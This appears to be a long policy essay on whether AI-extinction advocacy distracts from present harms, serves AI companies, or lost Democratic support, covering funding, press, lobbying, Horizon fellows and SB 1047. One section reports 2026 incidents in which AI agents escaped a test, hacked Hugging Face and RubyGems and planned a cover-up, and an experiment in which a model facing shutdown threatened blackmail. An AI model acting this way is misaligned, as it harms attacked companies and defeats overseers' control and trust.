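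Swoboda and colleagues also rely on Google search data collected in 2023 by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety camp. He found that searches for "algorithmic bias" and for the AI Now Institute went up after extinction risk became news that spring. He also fitted a simple statistical model to searches since January 2022. When interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organization, rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. For most other topics he found no clear effect. ChatGPT was drawing people to every AI subject in those months, and Grunewald admits that his model probably leaves out other causes. The search data is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the public turned away from the ethics researchers.

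### Press coverage

Critics have complained as much about whom the press covers as about what it reports. Several outlets profiled Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, when he left Google in spring 2023 and began to warn about extinction. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* describes a protest letter whose signers called this coverage the latest case of ignoring alarms from anyone who was not "a masculine tech executive".

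Extinction takes up a small share of news coverage of AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to list the harms each article mentioned, 47,731 in all, and sorted them into categories. In North America, societal risks accounted for 50.9% and existential risks for 6.7%. Even if every mention of existential risk there had replaced a mention of a present harm, present harms would have lost only about a fifteenth of the region's total mentions.

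The same three researchers reported similar results in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries and uses a different list of risks. Socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most coverage both overall and in left-leaning American outlets, while right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. A Democratic staffer who reads the left-leaning press would have seen far more coverage of jobs and inequality than of rogue AI.

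This may not hold for a staffer who reads newspapers that charge for access, because the researchers' software could not get past paywalls. They retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for the first study and 17.5% for the second. They also gave a brief mention the same weight as a front-page interview. The protest letter's signers were objecting to Hinton's prominence, which a count of harms can't measure. The totals also don't show what editors would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still scarce.

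### Researchers and donors

Roytburg and Miller's map of conference papers, described in the first section, is often useful for showing that the two fields are separate, but less so for showing that one has grown at the other's expense. In their data, 2,874 papers matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Ethics research had clearly not disappeared from these twelve conferences, although two of them exist mainly to publish it.

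Roytburg and Miller's measurements do confirm some distance between the fields. Starting from a safety researcher and moving from co-author to co-author, one can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five steps, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. They also found that a few go-betweens hold the fields together, but most of that dependence comes from the way co-authorship works in general, since a few people always write with many others. The best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields, and they still sit on 86.4% when the labels are shuffled.

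The separation between the fields could even count against the distraction argument, because if established researchers seldom cross between them, safety work isn't taking many of them away from ethics. It is more plausible that the fields compete for students. Bristow and colleagues record the critics' complaint that the safety camp has been better at recruiting on college campuses. Roytburg and Miller can't test this, because their network leaves out everyone with only one paper, which removes 78% of the authors and nearly all the newcomers. They say they are not judging the distraction argument, only suggesting that it helps keep the camps apart.

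Safety work has far more money than ethics work, as the first section showed, but safety grants reduced ethics groups' funding only if the donors would otherwise have paid for ethics work. Moskovitz and Tuna would more probably have given the money to their other causes, such as global health, or given it later.

The older foundations, which might really have switched sides, did not. Grunewald's figures, which Swoboda and colleagues also use, include these grants from the Ford Foundation:

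| Recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |

A few months after the extinction statement, the yearly value of DAIR's grant rose by about two thirds, and that of the Algorithmic Justice League's nearly quadrupled. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations move slowly, so they may have begun making these decisions before the spring. The grants might have been even bigger without the talk of extinction, though it's hard to see why. The main gap in the evidence is corporate spending. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs at a company, and foundation grants don't show how companies have since divided their budgets between ethics and safety teams.

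### Hearings, bills and appointments

Buolamwini has objected that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts legislative attention as well as resources. The concern about legislative attention matters most to a safety group looking for Democratic votes, and the studies of public opinion and newspapers barely address it.

Swoboda and colleagues answer the distraction argument with examples. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes in the second half of 2023. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk from the largest models. Representative Zoe Lofgren had also used the distraction argument against SB 1047. Newsom said that smaller, specialized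 models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could hold back the state's companies.

These examples show that politicians didn't forget about present harms, but not whether they did less about them than they otherwise would have. An executive order can have as many sections as its drafters want, and introducing a bill takes far less time than passing one.

The clearest example on the other side is the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as a climate summit spends little time on habitat loss. The organizers also said that other bodies were already handling issues such as bias. Both points are reasonable, but the summit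 still gave most of its risk roundtables to subjects connected to existential risk.

The critics' case is strongest where time is fixed. Suppose a state legislature's technology committee can work through ten AI bills in a session, with two staff members who understand the subject. A safety group persuades the chair to take up a bill on the most powerful models. Companies fight every clause, and the bill takes up the two staffers' spring, so the committee postpones a bill on hiring software until next year. Committee members care no less about discrimination than before, voters still rate bias as the more likely danger, and local newspapers still cover it. Neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments nor a count of news stories would detect the year's delay in addressing present harms.

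Appointments work the same way, since only one person can fill each seat. Bristow and colleagues quote critics who complain that safety advocates are better organized and have placed more sympathizers in influential jobs. In the protest letter that Free Press published, the signers similarly complain that they "remain marginalized" in official consultations.

Congress did hear from some of these critics. Mitchell (2024) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about her work on ethical AI at Google. In testimony published by Democrats on the House science committee, Bender warned against worrying about "fantasy scenarios instead of real-world risks and harms". Comparing how often critics and safety advocates testified would require a full list of witnesses.

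Attention to extinction can also increase the total time legislators spend on AI. A frightened legislature might set up a new committee or add technical staff, who could then work on hiring software as well. Some bills serve both camps, for instance by requiring outside audits or making developers liable for harm. In 2023, Alondra Nelson, a former Biden White House adviser, and her working group said that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserve urgent attention, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, asking for laws against both kinds of harm.

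Talk of extinction could therefore reduce or increase the time legislators spend on present harms, and examples alone can't show which. Hearing calendars and witness lists are public, so someone could count the days, witnesses and bills that a legislature gave to each subject before and after the spring of 2023, and compare committees that took up extinction risk with committees that didn't. Swoboda and colleagues did not attempt this, and until somebody does, the critics' claim about lawmakers' time is plausible but unproven.

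### When "safety" means extinction

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes the related argument that tying the term "AI safety" to existential risk puts off potential supporters. It may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction risk against safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, nearly all from before November 2023, to show how much the narrow meaning of the term leaves out. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on messy or unusual data. Others covered deliberate attacks on a model, poor monitoring, or robots and software agents that do damage while learning by trial and error. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. This breadth is partly a result of the review's method, because the search terms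 included "robust" as well as "safe", and the review left out most of the company reports and online forums where people discuss extinction. Still, an engineer who makes a medical program more reliable is doing safety work in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever they think of superintelligence.

If Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are right about resistance, safety advocates bring some of their political trouble on themselves. A senator who considers extinction a fantasy may dismiss a testing bill because of the people promoting it, even though the same tests would catch ordinary failures that worry the senator's constituents. A review of technical papers can't confirm this prediction about how people react. Researchers could check it with Hoes and Gilardi's method by describing the same testing bill to two groups of Democratic staffers, as protection against extinction to one and as product safety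 to the other, and comparing their support.

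## Does extinction-risk advocacy serve AI companies and tech billionaires?

Critics often add that someone profits from talk of extinction. They usually mean one of three charges, and each needs its own evidence. Criti-hype is criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims about its technology and so helps sell it. Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it into an advantage, for instance by backing a license that only the biggest firms can afford. A conflict of interest exists when someone who gives advice has money, a job or a family tie at stake. A volunteer with no connection to the industry could still be guilty of criti-hype, and a billionaire with shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest even when supporting a law that would hurt the company.

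### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", according to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The idea also applies outside AI. Someone who warns that a social network can control its users' minds has accepted the company's sales claims about how well its advertising works, but presents them as a danger.

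Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and the director of research at DAIR, make the fullest version of the charge against AI safety in *The AI Con* (2025). The book opens in late 2023 at a closed Senate forum, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy presented as mathematics, and a "ruse" that leaves people in awe of the technology and too distracted to notice what it does every day. They point instead to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a theft.

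Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers of AI seem to believe their own marketing, but think it matters more that the marketing works. Sincere belief in extinction risk therefore doesn't answer their criticism, but the critics still have to show that the warnings help sell anything.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay about rogue AI, weapons of mass destruction and AI-assisted tyranny. Seventeen days later the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes the timing and calls the essay "a pitch deck too", since investors like to hear that a technology is the most consequential in history.

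But investors rarely decide on a $30 billion deal because of an essay they read two weeks earlier, and Anthropic had a fast-growing business to show them. The timing proves only that the essay didn't deter them. Nvidia has also attracted money easily, even though its chief executive dismisses talk of doom.

There is better evidence that warnings help to *start* AI companies. Jacobin recounts that fear of what Google's DeepMind might build was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, and that Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, both times on the argument that careful people should build the technology first. Such a warning makes the company that issues it look good, gives worried engineers a reason to work there, and can bring free publicity. When headlines in June 2026 described Anthropic as calling for a pause, the technology critic Bode pointed out in *Selling You The End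 Of The World* that the company's post mostly described software that can now build other software.

All of this applies to warnings from companies, but not to warnings from campaigners who want those companies to stop, because an investor persuaded by the campaigners would expect the government to shut the companies down.

### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit Palisade Research studies AI hacking, explained that a model on a computer with no internet access was looking for the answer to a test problem. He said it found previously unknown software bugs that let it reach a machine it wasn't supposed to reach. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that nobody had told the model to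 attack Hugging Face.

Over the summer, outside researchers brought in by OpenAI reported that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and planned a cover-up on message boards they had built. Futrelle (2026) describes their 91-page report in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in *The Nation*. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a store of code that programmers everywhere rely on. The researchers who discovered that attack counted about 2,000 malicious packages, though OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

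Critics often dismiss the warnings as fiction, and these events make that reply much weaker. In May, on the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna discussed an experiment in which an Anthropic model, facing shutdown, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Bender described this as "interactive fiction". That was a reasonable objection, because researchers had invented the executive and the affair. But Hugging Face is a real company that noticed the intrusion and went to the police, so skeptics no longer have to take the AI company's word that something happened.

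Gebru didn't deny that the attack was serious. In Combs's report she called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" because it played the attack down. She would have expected someone to go to prison, but OpenAI had thanked Hugging Face for its "partnership" and the press was discussing rogue models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argued that basic engineering would have prevented the escape. She thought the word "rogue" helped OpenAI by excusing the company and making its models look unstoppable. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also rejects the word, but treats the underlying problems as important.

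This complaint treats the danger as real and blames OpenAI for it, whereas *The AI Con* treated the danger as imaginary. Safety advocates also blamed OpenAI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared it to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighborhood. He said nobody would admire the chemistry, and people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails. Gebru and the organization behind the pause letter therefore both blamed the company for the most important AI incident of the year. The critics and safety advocates still disagree about what comes next. Khlaaf sees a lapse that competent engineers could have avoided, while safety advocates expect the same behavior from stronger models that will be harder to contain.

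Other critics on the left still make the original charge. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, accepts that both are sincere. But he argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that describing a machine as scheming treats a figure of speech as a cause. He may be right about what goes on inside the model, but that makes little difference to the owner of a hacked server, who needs to know what the software will do next. Software can do damage without having goals, just as a thermostat can turn on the heating without wanting to.

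Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that such predictions generate press and impress investors. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a British campaign against AI harms, lists past alarms, including loss of control, and says that "none of that has come to pass." But by the time the piece appeared in October, loss of control had occurred, at least on a small scale. Jones makes a stronger point in asking for evidence behind the round numbers. The hacking incidents don't show that the chance of extinction is 10% rather than 1%, and journalists do tend to repeat whichever figure they hear.

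The left is now divided over the charge. Futrelle takes the risk seriously, and even *Jacobin* has run a rejection of the criti-hype argument, Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026).

Insiders have also asked for something that would not help their companies sell AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A cynic can fairly answer that the signers give up nothing until the government acts, and a company's lobbying is a better guide to what it wants than its employees' letters.

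### Regulatory capture

The accusation of regulatory capture reached Washington in the fall of 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed requiring companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that few companies could meet the terms. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. Her suspicion was plausible, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had already urged Congress to license advanced AI.

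Regulation could favor large AI companies in two ways. The simpler one is through compliance costs, since paperwork and audits take a bigger share of a small firm's budget. The other is through officials' reliance on industry expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than the officials who regulate them. Officials who recognize their own ignorance ask for help, and the people best able to give it work for the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can occur without bribery.

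Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, gave Politico the main reply to the argument about cost. He wrote that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources, and so would help start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said instead that any limit on who may do "risky" work would give today's leading companies an advantage.

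Each of them can be right about a different competitor. Suppose a license costs $20 million a year in staff, audits and delay, and that only companies training very expensive models need one:

| Company | Yearly revenue | License needed? | Cost as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $20 billion | Yes | 0.1% |
| Challenger | $1 billion | Yes | 2% |
| Start-up | $40 million | No | 0% |

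The start-up gains relative to every other company, as Levine predicted. But the challenger, the company most likely to threaten the leader soon, bears twenty times the leader's burden. Without the exemption, the license would cost the start-up half its revenue. Raji's objection is therefore strong against a broad license and weaker against a law with a high threshold, though it still has some force there.

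Some advocates of licensing also wanted fewer companies in the field. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, circulated a licensing plan meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet; RAND explained that it wasn't final. If a technology could kill millions, restricting it to a few supervised firms makes sense, as it does for nuclear material, but it also shields those firms from competition. Advocates of licensing should acknowledge this drawback and say how they would limit it, for instance through antitrust law.

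The biggest AI companies' later conduct suggests that most of them didn't expect to benefit from binding safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans but no license. Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had said in 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners", asked for amendments that weakened the bill and then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder law that relies mostly on disclosure.

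One could reply that companies oppose only regulation they haven't written. The lobbying record fits that theory well, but it fits much less well with the idea that safety advocates are the companies' helpers, because the two groups took opposite sides on the same bill.

They have fought over federal law too. The industry has long wanted a federal law that overrides state AI laws, which is called preemption. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes a 2026 federal draft that offered preemption of many state laws in exchange for new safety rules. Prominent safety groups rejected it and called it industry capture. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran ads against Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The ads focused on the state laws and didn't mention the draft's safety provisions. Leicht thinks the groups turned down real gains. If so, their mistake was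 to refuse a deal the companies would have liked, the opposite of what Raji feared.

### Conflicts of interest

Most of the documented ties run between Open Philanthropy and two companies. According to Politico, Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the next year. Moskovitz also took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. By the fall of 2023:

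- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of four members of Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, the grantmaker's former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and had once been Dario Amodei's roommate.
- Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, sat on the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring, to spend at his discretion, and he was recommending licenses to Congress.

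Open Philanthropy also funded fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute. Some of the ties have ended, as Matheny left the trust at the end of 2023 and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. Karnofsky's became closer when he joined Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic has since begun to fund super PACs, and Leicht describes Americans for Responsible Innovation as connected to one such super PAC network, Public First.

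Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the group, its funders or its grantees. The payment to OpenAI was a grant, so it bought no shares, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised that any return on his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. These answers deal well with the suspicion that someone is getting rich by warning of extinction. Moskovitz was also already worth nearly $19 billion and had easier ways to make more money.

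Giving the profits away doesn't remove the conflict. At the $380 billion valuation, a thousandth of Anthropic is worth $380 million, more than Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) committed to AI safety in 2025. A foundation that expects such a windfall can do more of what it considers good if the company prospers. Its staff may also have friends and spouses at Anthropic, and may believe that the company is the most careful of the competitors. All of this can affect which proposals seem sensible to them, even if none of them is greedy.

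If funders are biased, it should show in what they decline to fund. A funder with ties to Anthropic might readily support testing standards that Anthropic already meets, but hesitate to fund a campaign to halt every company, including Anthropic. Activists who want a pause have complained of this reluctance. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that historically preferred an "inside game" of quiet influence to public campaigning. That approach requires good relations with the companies, so it's where a conflict of interest can do the most harm.

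The charge fits some safety groups badly. PauseAI and Stop AI oppose both Anthropic and OpenAI. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays YouTube creators to warn the public about extinction, and one of those videos drew 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Future of Life Institute publicly attacked OpenAI over Hugging Face. Coxon gave up his job, and two more researchers, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, announced in September that they were leaving for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Such ties to AI companies can even be useful to the public, since former employees know what happens inside them.

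Legislators should worry when a billionaire has a stake in the companies that a bill would regulate, but a billionaire's money is not a conflict of interest in itself. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic therefore matters far more than his fortune from Facebook. On the podcast about Sanders, Bender advised listeners to "follow the money" and said that neither effective altruists nor their opponents on the technological right represent most people. But the AI-ethics community also has a technology billionaire behind it. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, has a network that helps to fund Humanity AI.

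Conflict of interest is the strongest of the three charges, because the basic facts are on record and Open Philanthropy disputed only what they meant. It gives lawmakers good reason to ask who pays an adviser, and to be wary when someone with ties to Anthropic recommends a rule that Anthropic also favors. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure" of the congressional fellows' backing, and the same standard would also suit think-tank experts and people who draft model bills. Disclosure won't tell anyone how likely a catastrophe is, and safety researchers' financial interests have no bearing on whether incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in happened.

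## Did the critique cost safety groups support among Democrats in Congress and their staff?

Democrats in Congress encountered the critique in three disputes between October 2023 and September 2024. Reporters revealed that a large safety funder was paying for experts in congressional offices. Members of a House committee then questioned the quality of AI safety research, and eight California Democrats asked their governor to veto a state bill on catastrophic risk. The dispute over the California bill was the only one in which Democrats in Congress openly worked to defeat something that safety groups wanted.

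### Experts on loan

Few congressional staffers have a technical background, so offices often borrow people who do. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work temporarily in Congress or a federal agency. Open Philanthropy effectively created one such nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Most had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology and took placements of one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*.

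In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* named the offices that had taken Horizon fellows. Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow, though Young's worked mostly on biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI, was then promoting the licensing plan that Deborah Raji thought would entrench the biggest companies. Horizon had also placed fellows with the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and three federal departments.

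Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Raji called the network's focus on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing." Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would legislate on AI once and then lose interest, so whoever had its attention first would decide what the law covered.

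Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or steer fellows to particular offices. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy promised ideological diversity but also invited applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. That invitation no longer appeared in Horizon's description of the program. Horizon could therefore have recruited people who agreed with its funder without screening for their beliefs.

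The Democratic offices defended the arrangement. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator made the decisions and the office benefited from its fellows' expertise. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator reached his own conclusions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. A Commerce Committee aide said the committee had since hired its fellow full time.

The program has grown since then. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in 2023. In early 2026, Horizon reported in a job advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate* that its fellowship had helped more than 100 experts into think tanks, Congress and federal agencies. It was recruiting again that summer, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists congressional offices and committees among the possible placements for the 2027 group.

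It is harder to tell what happened in Democratic offices alone. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It gave no dates for the placements, so the figures can't show a trend. Even a real shift toward Republicans might be unrelated to the critique, because Republicans had controlled both chambers since January 2025, and someone who wants to work on legislation does better in a majority office.

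A fellow also costs the office nothing, so accepting one doesn't prove that a senator shares the funder's fears, though it does suggest that the senator doesn't find the connection too embarrassing. According to the same article, the office of Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, drafted letters about the chipmaker Nvidia with Elizabeth Warren's office while Banks was hosting a Horizon fellow. Warren is one of the Senate's leading progressives, and the fellow's presence evidently didn't deter her staff from working with Banks's office.

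### The Biden administration and its critics in the party

Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 addressed concerns of both camps. It started work at several agencies on bias and other present harms. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, to set up an AI Safety Institute. Senior staff at RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, contributed extensively to the order.

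Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London, while in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She said that AI might endanger humanity's existence and that this demanded global action. She then asked whether it was not also existential for an older man to lose his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, or for a family when biased face-recognition software put a young father in prison.

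Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published around the end of that year, described the speech as an "unmistakable, if vague, critique" of the focus on existential risk. She rejected the idea that extinction should come first, but she didn't call the risk a fantasy. Her administration also went ahead with the AI Safety Institute, so safety advocates kept the policy even though they lost some control over the vocabulary.

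Other Democrats' positions varied that fall. Schumer said some experts were worried and others weren't, but with a danger so severe "we can't take the risk." Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire told a hearing that she was focused on AI's possible downsides. Cory Booker of New Jersey said he was concerned about "those existential things" too, but that software was already screening résumés and most Americans didn't know it. He also said the technology industry often fails to select for "diversity of America."

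Valerie Foushee of North Carolina was much harsher. At a House hearing in October, she called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" and said they should not come before bias, privacy and cybersecurity. Politico noted that Booker, Harris and Foushee are all Black, unlike most of the lawmakers sympathetic to effective altruists. Safiya Noble, who studies technology and race at UCLA, said this was unsurprising because Black communities bear most of AI's present harms. If she is right, Black lawmakers had reasons to put those harms first even without the critique of longtermism.

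Ted Lieu of California made a complaint that safety groups could have addressed. In November, a representative of the Future of Life Institute urged him to restrict open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Lieu did not commit himself. Minutes later, he told Politico that he thought people who warned of existential threats were sincere, but that very few of them ever asked him to regulate biased face recognition.

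Lieu was already willing to legislate against catastrophe. That April, he had introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. He objected to what the advocates left out, and an organization could address that by supporting a bill on face recognition without changing its position on extinction risk.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On November 2, 2023, three days after Biden's order, NIST officials told House Science Committee staff that the agency planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. A spokesperson for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, said there was no sign of a competition or a public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

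On December 14, Republicans Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte and Democrats Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Foushee wrote to NIST's director. They asked NIST to award the money openly, hold safety researchers to the scientific standards it applied to everyone else, and brief them on the institute's plans (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023).

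They also wrote that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and that its members disagreed about basic definitions. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quotes the further charge that outside groups "hide behind secrecy". A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not been peer-reviewed.

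Politico's two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, both said that RAND was one of the two intended recipients and that committee members and staff were uneasy about RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. The policy specialist complained that people who study existential risk had no benchmarks. Neither source worked for the committee, and one worked in an industry that NIST's standards would affect. Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment.

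If the two sources were right, the critique of effective altruism had reached the committee and made members warier of a group that safety advocates trusted. But a committee that oversees science funding would object to any grant made without competition. Three of the letter's signatories were Republicans, so a left-wing critique is at best part of the explanation. The signatories also asked for better safety research, and they did not ask to close the institute or exclude RAND. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything. A delay and some embarrassment for RAND would have done safety advocates little harm.

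The doubts about measurement do overlap with the AI-ethics community's work. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system with no set purpose, but a lawmaker could reach much the same view without having heard of TESCREAL. Some researchers who work on safety in the ordinary engineering sense had also begun to avoid the field's name. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology told Politico that he now calls his subject "systems safety" because "AI safety" had become "a tainted word".

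### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of his bill in September 2023 and introduced the full text, SB 1047, the following February. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the electric grid, and take reasonable care to prevent it. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down while it was in their possession. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and small companies.

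The youth group Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the one-sentence statement on extinction, supported it. But the coalition was wider than the safety movement. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the family advocacy group ParentsTogether Action all asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. ParentsTogether Action (2024) told him that parents were always "playing catch up" with dangers such as social media and gun violence. These organizations did not need to accept longtermism to want large companies to test their products.

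The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to an encyclopedia article on the bill. On August 7, Lofgren, who represents San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

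That is nearly the same distraction argument the critics make. But Lofgren also objected that the science of testing was too immature to support legal duties, that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and that companies might leave California or withhold products there. She spent the most space on open source, and near the end she summed up her concern as the effect on the state's "innovation economy".

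Wiener answered four days later. In Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he denied that the bill was about existential risk. He said it targeted new pathogens and massive cyberattacks, dangers that Biden's order had also covered. He explained that California's legislature usually takes up one problem per bill, whereas Congress tends to combine many in a package. About 30 other AI bills were still moving through the legislature, and he listed nine, including AB 2930, which would have made companies assess automated decision tools such as hiring software. He added that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed these bills.

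Wiener also corrected Lofgren's account of the shutdown rule, which did not apply to a model once it had left the developer's control. He wrote that she had not raised her concerns with him before sending the letter.

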